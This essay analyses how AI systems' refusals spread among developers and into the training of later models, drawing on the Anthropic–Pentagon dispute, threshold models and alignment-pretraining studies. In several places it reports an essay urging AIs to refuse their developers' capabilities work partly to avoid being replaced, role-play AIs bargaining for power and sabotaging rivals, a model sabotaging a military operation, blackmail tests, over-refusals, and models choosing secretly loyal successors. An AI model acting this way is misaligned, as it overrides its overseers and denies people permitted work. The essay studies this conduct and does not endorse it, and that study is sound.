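Regulators could limit these effects by collecting statistics only about institutional customers and by treating a refusal as a reason to examine a delegation, not as an offence in itself. They could not remove the effects entirely, because an office that knows a refusal may come up in court has a reason to prefer a supplier whose system never refuses.

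A developer that chooses what to disclose can publicise the refusals that make it look principled and leave out the embarrassing ones. It may also have its system add warnings mainly to shift blame to customers if something goes wrong. A standard reporting format would leave less room for this. For each type of task, it could require the number of requests, refusals and distinct organisations, and the system's version. The developer would still control the underlying log, so the weakness that Americans for Responsible Innovation identified in SB 53 would remain unless regulators could inspect that log.

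Regulators could also check some claims without seeing the log. Suppose a company reports that its system declines 90% of requests for final benefit rulings. A regulator could open an ordinary business account and send 100 typical requests. If the report is accurate, the system should decline about 84 to 96 of them. If it declines only 60, the company should have to explain whether its figure is wrong or its system treats some customers differently.

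## Whether one developer's refusals influence its rivals

Rival developers can do more about a refusal than a regulator or a court, because they decide which tasks the replacement system will accept. If the company behind the second system in the benefits case also left final rulings to officials, the city would have to find a third supplier. But the company might instead see every refusal by a rival as a chance to win a customer.

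### Ten developers with different thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how decisions like these can spread in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must act before she joins. In his main example, a riot, someone with a threshold of 0 will throw a stone alone, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others are rioting. For a developer, the threshold is the number of rivals that must decline a type of task before it declines too. A developer may have a high threshold because it fears losing customers or sees little wrong with the task.

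Suppose ten developers sell systems that could make final benefit rulings, and their thresholds run from 0 to 9. The developer with a threshold of 0 refuses whatever the others do. One refusal is enough for the developer with a threshold of 1, two are enough for the developer with a threshold of 2, and the process continues until all ten refuse. As a formula:

refusals in the next round = number of developers whose threshold is no higher than the number of refusals so far

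Starting from zero, the count goes 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10.

If the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. The first developer still refuses, but nobody else will act on a single refusal, so the process stops there. Granovetter concluded that an outcome can reveal very little about what the members of a group want. A journalist who saw nine developers accepting the work might think they had no objection to machine rulings, when a refusal by any one of them could lead the other eight to refuse.

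Suppose instead that one of the ten never refuses, and the other nine have thresholds from 0 to 8. Refusals spread to all nine, and the city buys its rulings from the tenth. The task still gets done, as it did when only one developer refused, but nine developers now decline the work and expect each other to decline it. If they also expect disapproval for taking it up again, they have a norm in Bicchieri's sense. That could matter later, for example if a legislature considers banning machine rulings and only one supplier has a business to defend.

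A developer that never refuses prevents more refusals if its rivals were relying on it to refuse early. If it replaces the developer with a threshold of 4, which would have refused after four others did, refusals stop at four because the next developer is waiting for a fifth.

| Thresholds | Developers refusing at the end | Can the city still buy the rulings? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 10 | No |
| 0 to 9, with the 1 changed to 2 | 1 | Yes |
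| 0 to 8, plus one that never refuses | 9 | Yes |
| 0 to 9, but the developer at 4 never refuses | 4 | Yes |

In this version of the model, other developers' refusals can only encourage a developer to refuse, but competition can make them have the opposite effect. If a hundred cities want machine rulings and ten suppliers share the work equally, each supplier has ten contracts. Once eight have dropped out, the remaining two have fifty each, so the ninth developer to refuse gives up fifty contracts, while the first gave up only ten. A company might therefore be willing to refuse alongside two rivals but not alongside eight.

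Rivals also have to notice the refusal. The second system's maker cannot read the first system's logs, and the benefits office has no reason to mention that another company turned it down. Rivals can see disputes that reach the news, the results of their own tests, and published policies such as Anthropic's constitution.

A series of visible refusals does not prove that one developer influenced another. Ten developers that fear the same lawsuit might all stop within a week without caring what the others did. Proving influence requires knowing whether the later developers would have refused if the first had not, which cannot be determined from the order of events.

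### Whether competition erases the differences

Thresholds would hardly matter if competition forced every developer into the same policy. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) present the case that competition will do this, then argue against it. They use "character" to mean a system's stable ways of behaving in ethically significant situations, including what it refuses to do.

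The case starts with companies' competition for profit, satisfied users, public approval, and economic and military power. These pressures may leave only a narrow range of AI characters, and in some settings, such as military ones, perhaps only systems that never refuse. Or they may push companies to let customers choose, making a developer's limit a default setting that anybody can switch off. Users can also get around a limit by tricking the system, splitting a task into innocent-looking parts, or retraining the model. Governments will make their own demands once AI systems are powerful enough to threaten them.

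MacAskill and Davidson accept that all this narrows the choice considerably, but they think the constraints are loose. Companies with very different cultures survive in the same market, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already behave differently. They expect only a handful of companies to lead the field, and each may copy what seems to work for the others. At the most important time, one company might lead with no rival close enough to put pressure on it. Progress may also be too fast for markets to eliminate choices that put a company at only a slight disadvantage.

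Some limits lose a developer almost no business. Constitutional crises are rare, so customers are unlikely to change supplier over how a system would behave in one. This point doesn't help much with the first system in the benefits case, because its developer loses a whole contract each time the system declines to make final rulings.

Public expectations may do more to help a developer whose systems refuse some tasks, since people could still come to see AI systems either as having ethical commitments or as pure instruments. MacAskill and Davidson think the first systems people use will influence which view becomes common, and that companies will then build systems to fit that view. Refusing would be a competitive advantage if people expect AI to have ethical commitments, but a disadvantage if they expect a pure instrument.

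In Granovetter's terms, a public that expects limits lowers every developer's threshold at once. But managers, not the public, buy the systems that rule on benefit claims, and those managers have a backlog to clear. Claimants never deal with either system, so public expectations would have to reach the managers through voters, newspapers or the law. The essay also doesn't measure how much a limit costs or how long expectations last, so it shows only that early refusals could matter. Its reply is weakest where one very large customer wants no limits and has other suppliers.

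### The two limits that Anthropic kept

The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, was such a customer. Its intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but still would not allow the department to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the department used its models.

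Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also said that removing the limits would contradict its values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

The department said it did not want to do what the limits ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a supplier could write such limits into a military contract.

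On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

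More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* describes the designation as a tool mainly for protecting American systems from foreign intelligence agencies, terrorists and companies open to hostile control. The government had never used it this way against an American company.

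The replacement was less complete than in the benefits case. The president's order allowed a six-month phase-out, and in October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude.

### Two courts, two answers

The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had punished it without a prior hearing. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger, and that his department kept negotiating with it afterwards.

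*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's final order blocks the wider penalties against Anthropic but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another provider.

A month later the other court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the second statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the company's exclusion from the department's supply chain. The law defines a supply chain risk as, among other things, the risk that somebody may sabotage or manipulate a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for finding such a risk because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. He also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the department excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting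 AI regulation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still ongoing in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

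For now, a developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms can expect to lose much more than one agreement. The same two courts had also split in their preliminary rulings in the spring. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported then that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that other agencies could still work with Anthropic. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Those possible losses make its refusal a costly signal of commitment, but they also discourage other developers from doing the same.

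### How rivals and their employees responded

Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI took the business while claiming limits close to Anthropic's. But Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", so it is unclear how much these prohibitions added to existing law. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, already held the same view, or wanted to reassure its own staff and customers.

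In March, some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic. Four technology trade associations filed another. These briefs are some evidence of what Bicchieri calls normative expectations, because people at rival companies were willing to be seen supporting the company that refused. They are weaker evidence that any rival will refuse, because an engineer can defend another company's right to turn down a contract and still want her own employer to sign it.

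A contract document released in September suggests that a customer can press directly for fewer refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that The Intercept had obtained a version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon through a freedom of information lawsuit. That version included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also denied that the two sides had agreed to it.

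The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the contract it received was the signed version, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard the confirmation. A separate document shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of the expanded contract on February 6, so the request for it came before Anthropic's final refusal, although the department had been arguing with Anthropic about limits since the autumn.

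If OpenAI's account is right, the episode supports both sides of the competition dispute. The customer tried to have refusals removed from the product, as the pessimists predict. The supplier said no and kept the contract, as MacAskill and Davidson would expect if the constraints are loose. However, striking out the phrase does not show how often the delivered model refuses.

The government's punishment of Anthropic may have influenced rivals more than the company's refusal did. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Among the ten developers with thresholds from 0 to 9, such an example might make each of the nine with thresholds above 0 wait for one more refusal before refusing itself. Their thresholds would then run from 2 to 10, and none of them would follow the first developer to refuse. One threat can have this effect without changing any developer's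 mind about the task.

The appeal therefore matters to more companies than Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic's petition argues the ruling puts American businesses at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA, one of the trade associations that supported Anthropic, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), calling the decision troubling and saying it increases uncertainty for contractors. If the full court reverses the ruling, refusing will become less risky for every supplier.

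### A company refused, not a model

The refusal in the February dispute came from people at Anthropic, not from Claude. They refused to sign a contract after months of emails, and they gave the customer notice. A model, by contrast, usually refuses in the middle of a job, over a limit that nobody has negotiated and that the customer may not have known about.

The D.C. Circuit nevertheless treated the two kinds of refusal as parts of one problem. Katsas noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. In its California briefs, the government repeatedly cited one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The Northern District of California found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem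 once it knew. Nothing suggested that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

Those refusals look like ordinary over-refusals, yet the government used them as evidence against the company in a dispute about weapons and surveillance. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The government had conceded in California that the same could be said of every rival's model. A rival that wants military work may conclude that it should remove all kinds of refusals, including those worth keeping.

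As in the dispute, a developer whose model refused a task would lose business to another supplier that was ready to do it. A developer also chooses in advance what its model will decline, much as it chooses its contract terms, so the prospect of losing business should affect both decisions. But rivals could see how much business the refuser lost in the dispute, and a model's refusal would not get the same publicity. A system that declines to rule on benefit appeals might lose its developer one municipal contract, and rivals would probably never hear about it. To influence them, the developer would have to announce the limit as a policy or refuse so often that buyers began to talk.

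MacAskill and Davidson had imagined a similar conflict, in which a model comes to believe that a military operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses its developer of building an ideological weapon, and the military switches to a competitor's obedient model. Anthropic sabotaged nothing and announced its limits openly, but it faced much the same accusation and also lost the military as a customer. In a happier version of the scenario, the model follows clear rules that both political parties helped write beforehand, including rules on when it will refuse military work. A rival could adopt rules like those without appearing to take Anthropic's side.

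### Facial recognition in 2020

In two earlier episodes, companies also held back a technology that others could supply. The better-known one looks very much like Granovetter's chain. On June 8, 2020, IBM told the US Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its product, Rekognition. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed it.

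All three decisions also had a common cause. A police officer in Minneapolis had murdered George Floyd on May 25, and protests against police violence had spread across the country. Researchers had been reporting for two years that some facial-analysis systems made more mistakes on people with darker skin, and civil liberties groups were campaigning against police use. IBM's letter probably affected the timing, since Amazon had defended its sales to the police for years and reversed itself within two days. But the same pressure might well have led Amazon and Microsoft to act that month without IBM.

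The limits lasted longer than many critics expected, with some exceptions. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In 2024 Microsoft barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. But IBM agreed in 2023 to develop a biometrics system for the British government that included facial matching. In early 2024 a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that used Rekognition, and Amazon denied relaxing its pause.

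Throughout this period, police departments could buy facial recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia. The three withdrawals therefore resemble the case in which most developers refuse and one never does. The companies that had adopted the limit kept it for years, while the police went on using the technology.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

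At least one person followed OpenAI's example to help establish a safety norm. Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, said in June that he had trained his own copy of GPT-2 and would publish it. After discussing the plan with OpenAI and others, he decided not to. He did not think GPT-2 was especially dangerous, but he expected that somebody would eventually build a model that was, and he wanted developers to have accepted safety norms by then. Anyone with enough computing power could still make another copy, so his reasoning was almost exactly the norm-based defence of a refusal that doesn't prevent the outcome.

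Others released similar models while OpenAI was still withholding the full version of GPT-2. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, partly to show how easy it was to make one. In September, the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger language model. When OpenAI later released the full GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

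Leahy's decision is better evidence of influence than anything in the facial-recognition case, because he had announced the opposite plan and explained why he changed his mind. But he was one student, and the limit on GPT-2 lasted only nine months. The broader practice of restricting access lasted longer. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through a controlled service and did not publish the model. Restricting access also protected a product OpenAI wanted to sell, so business interests explain the decision at least as well as a norm does.

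### Competing on fewer refusals

Some developers advertise that their models refuse less. When xAI introduced Grok in 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. Anthropic advertised in 2024 that its Claude 3 models were less likely than their predecessors to refuse harmless requests.

These two claims should affect a norm differently. A developer that eliminates mistaken refusals keeps the same limits and makes its remaining refusals more informative. A developer that promises to do what others won't is offering its system as the replacement when they refuse. Buyers may have trouble telling which they are getting. In the *Blind Refusal* study, for example, Grok-4 was more permissive but did not show better judgment about rules.

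An advertisement of the second kind also publicizes other companies' refusals, which supports the empirical expectation behind a norm. But it weakens the normative expectation, because a well-known company is telling the public that it sees nothing wrong with accepting. If customers reward the company, other developers learn that breaking the limit is profitable. If customers are embarrassed to buy from it, the advertisement may strengthen the limit instead.

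A developer that wants rivals to copy a limit therefore has a practical reason to refuse narrowly. If the first system refused all help with benefit appeals, a competitor could present itself as the supplier that helps cities serve claimants. But the first system summarises evidence and drafts rulings, and declines only to decide the appeals. A competitor therefore has to advertise that its own system decides people's benefits, which may be harder to sell to a city council.

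### Refusing to build more capable AI

The most ambitious proposal is for AI systems to refuse work for their own developers. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an essay on an internet forum, notes that AI companies plan to use their models to build more powerful ones, and argues that models with any say over that research should decline whatever is not mainly about safety. It reasons that the companies that move fastest will take the least care, so a model that speeds up its own company's work also speeds up a dangerous race. It also appeals to the models' own interests, since a model that helps build its successor is helping to replace itself.

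In the comments below the essay, one reader raises the replaceability argument. A model might reason that if it refuses to build its successor, another company's AI will do it anyway. Another reader answers that people keep racing partly because they are unsure how real the danger is, and that more capable AI systems should become surer about the danger and better at coordinating with each other. The essay is less confident and acknowledges that AI systems may be unable to coordinate, and that companies can punish refusals or keep trying until a model complies.

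Copies of one model share the same training, so thousands of research agents at one company might refuse together. Other companies' models would still have their own thresholds for refusing. A single developer whose models never refuse would do more harm here than in the benefits case, where it wins some contracts while the other nine developers keep their norm. In a race to build more capable AI, that developer pulls ahead, and its models may become the ones that most people use and most rivals imitate. The other developers' norm could then apply only to the less capable systems.

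The comments also describe role-playing exercises in which people acted as governments, companies and AI systems. In one, the AI systems refused to make themselves rapidly more powerful because they doubted that they could control the result. In another, an American AI refused to work on capabilities until its company put people the AI trusted in power, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress. The second AI used its refusal to bargain for political control, which goes well beyond conscientious objection. Because people played the AI systems, the exercises are only evidence of how people imagine an AI might behave.

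A developer that agreed with the essay could slow its own capabilities research and announce that it had done so, without waiting for its models to object. Rivals would learn more from that than from a model's refusal inside the company, which they would probably never see and which the developer could remove before releasing the next version.

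## How refusals enter the training of later models

A refusal that rivals never hear about could still influence later AI models, because developers train new models partly on text that earlier ones wrote. Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a *base model*, which can continue any text but hasn't learned to act as an assistant. In *post-training*, the developer uses example conversations and rewards for good answers to turn it into an assistant. The first system's refusal in the benefits case could be used in either stage, but so could the second system's rulings.

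### Four routes into training data

A refusal can enter pretraining if somebody publishes it. The manager might post a screenshot, or a journalist might write about the case. If a web crawler copies the text and the developer's filters don't remove it, it becomes a tiny part of the next model's training data.

Something similar has happened with published transcripts of a model's misbehaviour. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 partly on public internet text up to March 2025. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, the company reported that an early version sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, probably because the company had published the transcripts. To correct this, Anthropic trained the model to answer prompts from the research paper as an older, unaffected model would, which removed most but not all of the behaviour. According to Willison,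 Anthropic also began putting machine-readable markers in the transcripts it publishes so that developers can leave them out of pretraining.

A developer can also collect an existing model's replies to many requests, remove those it doesn't want and train a new model to imitate the rest. If it keeps the refusals, the new model learns to refuse similar requests. This can happen by accident too. The Hindu reported that in 2023 xAI's Grok declined to answer a question, citing OpenAI's policy. An xAI engineer explained that the web is full of ChatGPT's outputs and that the company had picked some up with its training data. Grok had apparently learned to cite OpenAI's policy without anybody at xAI deciding to adopt it.

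Refusals can also enter training through the developer's own logs. If its contracts and privacy rules allow, a developer can keep conversations and have people or another model rate the answers. It uses the ratings to train a *preference model*, which predicts how highly raters would score an answer, and then rewards the next assistant for answers that the preference model scores highly. The manager in the benefits case might give the refusal a thumbs-down, and enough ratings like hers could train the next version to make final rulings. A rater who worked from the developer's written policy might mark the same refusal as correct.

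Models now help write the training data for their successors. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude invent situations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical problem, draft the answers, and rewrite each one to fit the company's constitution. In tests designed to elicit blackmail or other misconduct, the model trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on answers that had not been rewritten. The judgment of the model that rewrites the answers can therefore have a large effect on the model that learns from them. Bad habits could spread in the same way, including one that Pattison and colleagues documented, the refusal to help people get around even unjust rules.

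A private refusal can enter training by only some of these routes. It cannot reach pretraining through the web unless somebody leaks it. It can reach the developer's post-training through the logs, although many business contracts forbid training on a customer's data. When a model writes training data, the tendency behind the refusal affects that data, even though the refusal itself is not used. A system that declines to issue final rulings for one city will probably also write examples in which an assistant declines to issue them.

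| Route | What has to happen | Can a private refusal take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Somebody publishes the refusal and a developer collects the page | No |
| One model's answers train another | A developer obtains the first model's answers | Only if somebody with access to the records shares them |
| Logs and ratings | The developer keeps the conversation and trains on it | Yes, if the contract allows |
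| Model-written training data | A model with the same tendency writes the examples | No, but the tendency behind it can |

### Base models that already refused

By 2024, some base models were refusing requests before any post-training. Researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three small base models and to the chat models built from them. The base models refused 48% of these requests on average, and post-training raised the rate to 90% in the chat models.

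The base models may have refused because their training data included ChatGPT's refusals from the web. Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 both came out after ChatGPT, and their refusals often sounded like a chatbot's. But Meta trained the third model, LLaMA 1, on text from before ChatGPT's release, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were blunter, and some cited ignorance or inability. People often write that they can't help because they don't know how, so a model that predicts human text will sometimes produce the same answer. If a refusal means declining a task the system can do, some of LLaMA's answers were not refusals.

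The developers' own choices are another possible explanation. Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining text. Alibaba used earlier models to write some of Qwen2's pretraining text and added examples of instructions. It may have done the same for Qwen2's predecessor, Qwen 1.5, which was the model tested. A base model trained on such text could learn to refuse without reading any ChatGPT transcripts from the web. The comparison cannot separate these causes, because the three models differed in many ways besides their exposure to ChatGPT.

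### Documents about well-behaved AI

A cleaner test is to train several models whose training data differs only in what it says about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then on 50 billion more tokens in a final stage of pretraining called *midtraining*.

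The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. Other AI models wrote the almost 15 million invented documents, which included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. The documents also explained why the AI had not taken the alternative.

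They then gave each model 2,671 scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. One action was *misaligned*, meaning it served the AI's own goals against its developers' wishes. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model read about AI | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
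|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 13% | 9% |

Training on the documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on another 1,503 scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents. All four models then went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This narrowed the gap, but the model trained on the documents about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action much less often than the others.

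The documents about badly behaved AI made the base model slightly worse, yet after post-training it did better than the model trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the model remained worse after post-training, at about 45%.

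Many of the documents about well-behaved AI describe a system that considers a tempting action, declines it and explains why. A published refusal with a good explanation is similar, so the result gives some reason to think published refusals could influence later models. However, the researchers based the documents on the same scenarios they used in the main test. General fiction about kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well. OLMo 3, an existing model of similar size, chose the misaligned action only 15% of the time without any of these documents, so ordinary training can achieve nearly as much. The experiment also did not vary whether another AI then did what the first had declined.

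### Replications and criticism

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about badly behaved AI. They then trained both to solve problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, without safety training.

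On questions like those in the original test, the good documents still led to better answers than the bad ones, but the difference was smaller. It mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations, where both copies did at least as well as a model that had read neither set. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misconduct may make a model more alert to the subject, whether the AI in the document behaves well or badly.

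The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* also argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude, for example, mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, despite the science fiction in its pretraining data.

Anthropic's results are more favourable. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AI characters. In further experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. These results may not conflict with OpenAI's, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI left out safety training. The documents may help most when later training rewards similar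 behaviour.

Two other experiments support this. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could learn different values from identical later training if they had first been trained on different documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, but showed that later training can easily cancel it. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shared out the work or by choosing the cheapest crew. One model was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which both methods gave the same answer. When the two methods later gave different answers, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

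The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen despite the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. When a model refuses a task and another system does it anyway, the completed work is the kind of conflicting example that could produce this result. A later model trained on such work might explain why people should decide benefit appeals and then decide them itself.

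### How completed tasks dilute refusals

Suppose requesters bring 1,000 tasks to the first system, which completes 700 and refuses 300. Other systems complete all 300. The combined record contains 1,000 completions and 300 refusals, so refusals are 23% of the 1,300 responses. Curators, the people who select the training data, may then remove refusals because many look like mistakes or poor service. If they discard 90% of them, 30 remain among 1,030 responses, or about 3%. As a formula:

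share of refusals = *kr* ÷ (1 + *kr*)

Here *r* is the share of tasks refused and *k* is the share of refusals that curators keep.

| Record | Refusals | Completions | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer's log | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Replacements' logs | 0 | 300 | 0% |
| All responses combined | 300 | 1,000 | 23% |
| All responses, after curators discard 90% of refusals | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
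| Only the 300 disputed tasks, after the same discard | 30 | 300 | 9% |

Completions by other systems dilute a model's refusals in training data only if someone combines the records, as can happen on the public web. A developer that trains only on its own logs would have its model's refusals of the disputed tasks but not its competitors' completions. The competitors' logs would contain only completions of those tasks, so each company could end up reinforcing its own policy.

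The dilution of refusals in a combined record could compound with each new model. Suppose the next model imitates the record and refuses 23% of tasks, and other systems again complete whatever it refuses. Refusals would make up 19% of the next record and 16% of the one after that. If curators also discarded 90% of refusals every time, the share would fall to 3% and then to 0.3%. Refusals would almost disappear even though no developer had decided to abandon the limit. In practice, developers choose examples and rewards deliberately, so a developer who wanted to preserve the limit could keep or repeat the refusals that express it.

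A 3% share could still be large enough to matter. The documents that Tice and colleagues added made up only about 1% of their models' training data, and 2% of the examples were enough to change the behaviour of the crew-assigning model. In both cases, however, the few examples all supported the same answer to a question that the rest of the data left more open. By contrast, the curated record of disputed tasks contains ten completions that contradict each refusal.

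### Normal or futile

A model can learn from the record that a refusal was futile only if the record connects the refusal to the completion that followed. If the two appear in separate transcripts, the transcripts show some assistants declining final rulings and others accepting them, and the model may learn that both responses are normal. If the transcripts name the assistants, it may learn that only certain ones decline. In one of the tests by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that a model can associate good behaviour with one particular character.

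A newspaper article about the benefits case would connect the two responses. The journalist could write that the first system kept to its role and the city chose another supplier, or that the system objected and achieved nothing. Both accounts would be accurate, but a model might learn from the second that objecting is pointless. Researchers could test this by training three models on different versions of the same documents about an AI that declines a task. The first version would end with the refusal. In the second, another AI would complete the task, and in the third, the narrator would also say that the refusal had been useless. If the second model refused as often as the first but the third refused less, the drop would be due to the narrator's comment rather than the other AI completing the task.

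Models seem to learn at least as much from the reasons for a refusal as from the refusal itself. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to do something unethical, in situations much like those in the test. The model's rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A log entry that records only a refusal would therefore probably teach a later model little. However, the tests concerned blackmail and sabotage, where the case for refusing is much more obvious than it is for a lawful request to decide benefit appeals.

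In some of the logged conversations Kireyev studied, a model refused a request and then complied when the user sent a blank message. A developer that trained on these conversations without correcting them could teach its next model to refuse once and then comply.

### Learning the wrong cue

Even if a later model learns to refuse, it may connect the refusal with the wrong feature of the request. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public. About 250 training examples taught the model to correct false claims in questions about inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. As a result, it also denied true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

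To check whether the examples were the cause, the researchers trained further models with different numbers of them. Removing the examples reduced the mistake, as did adding correctly answered questions about real inventions. The researchers also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request about invoices and vouchers, apparently because the financial vocabulary made it look like fraud. Anthropic has not published that model's training data, so the cause is less certain than in Tülu 3.

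If most of the training transcripts that mention a benefits claimant contain a refusal, a later model may refuse to summarise a claimant's evidence or explain how to file an appeal. Transcripts in which the first system declines to issue a ruling but drafts one for an official are better training data, because the two requests use almost the same words and differ in who makes the decision. A curator who kept the drafts but deleted the refusals would remove that contrast.

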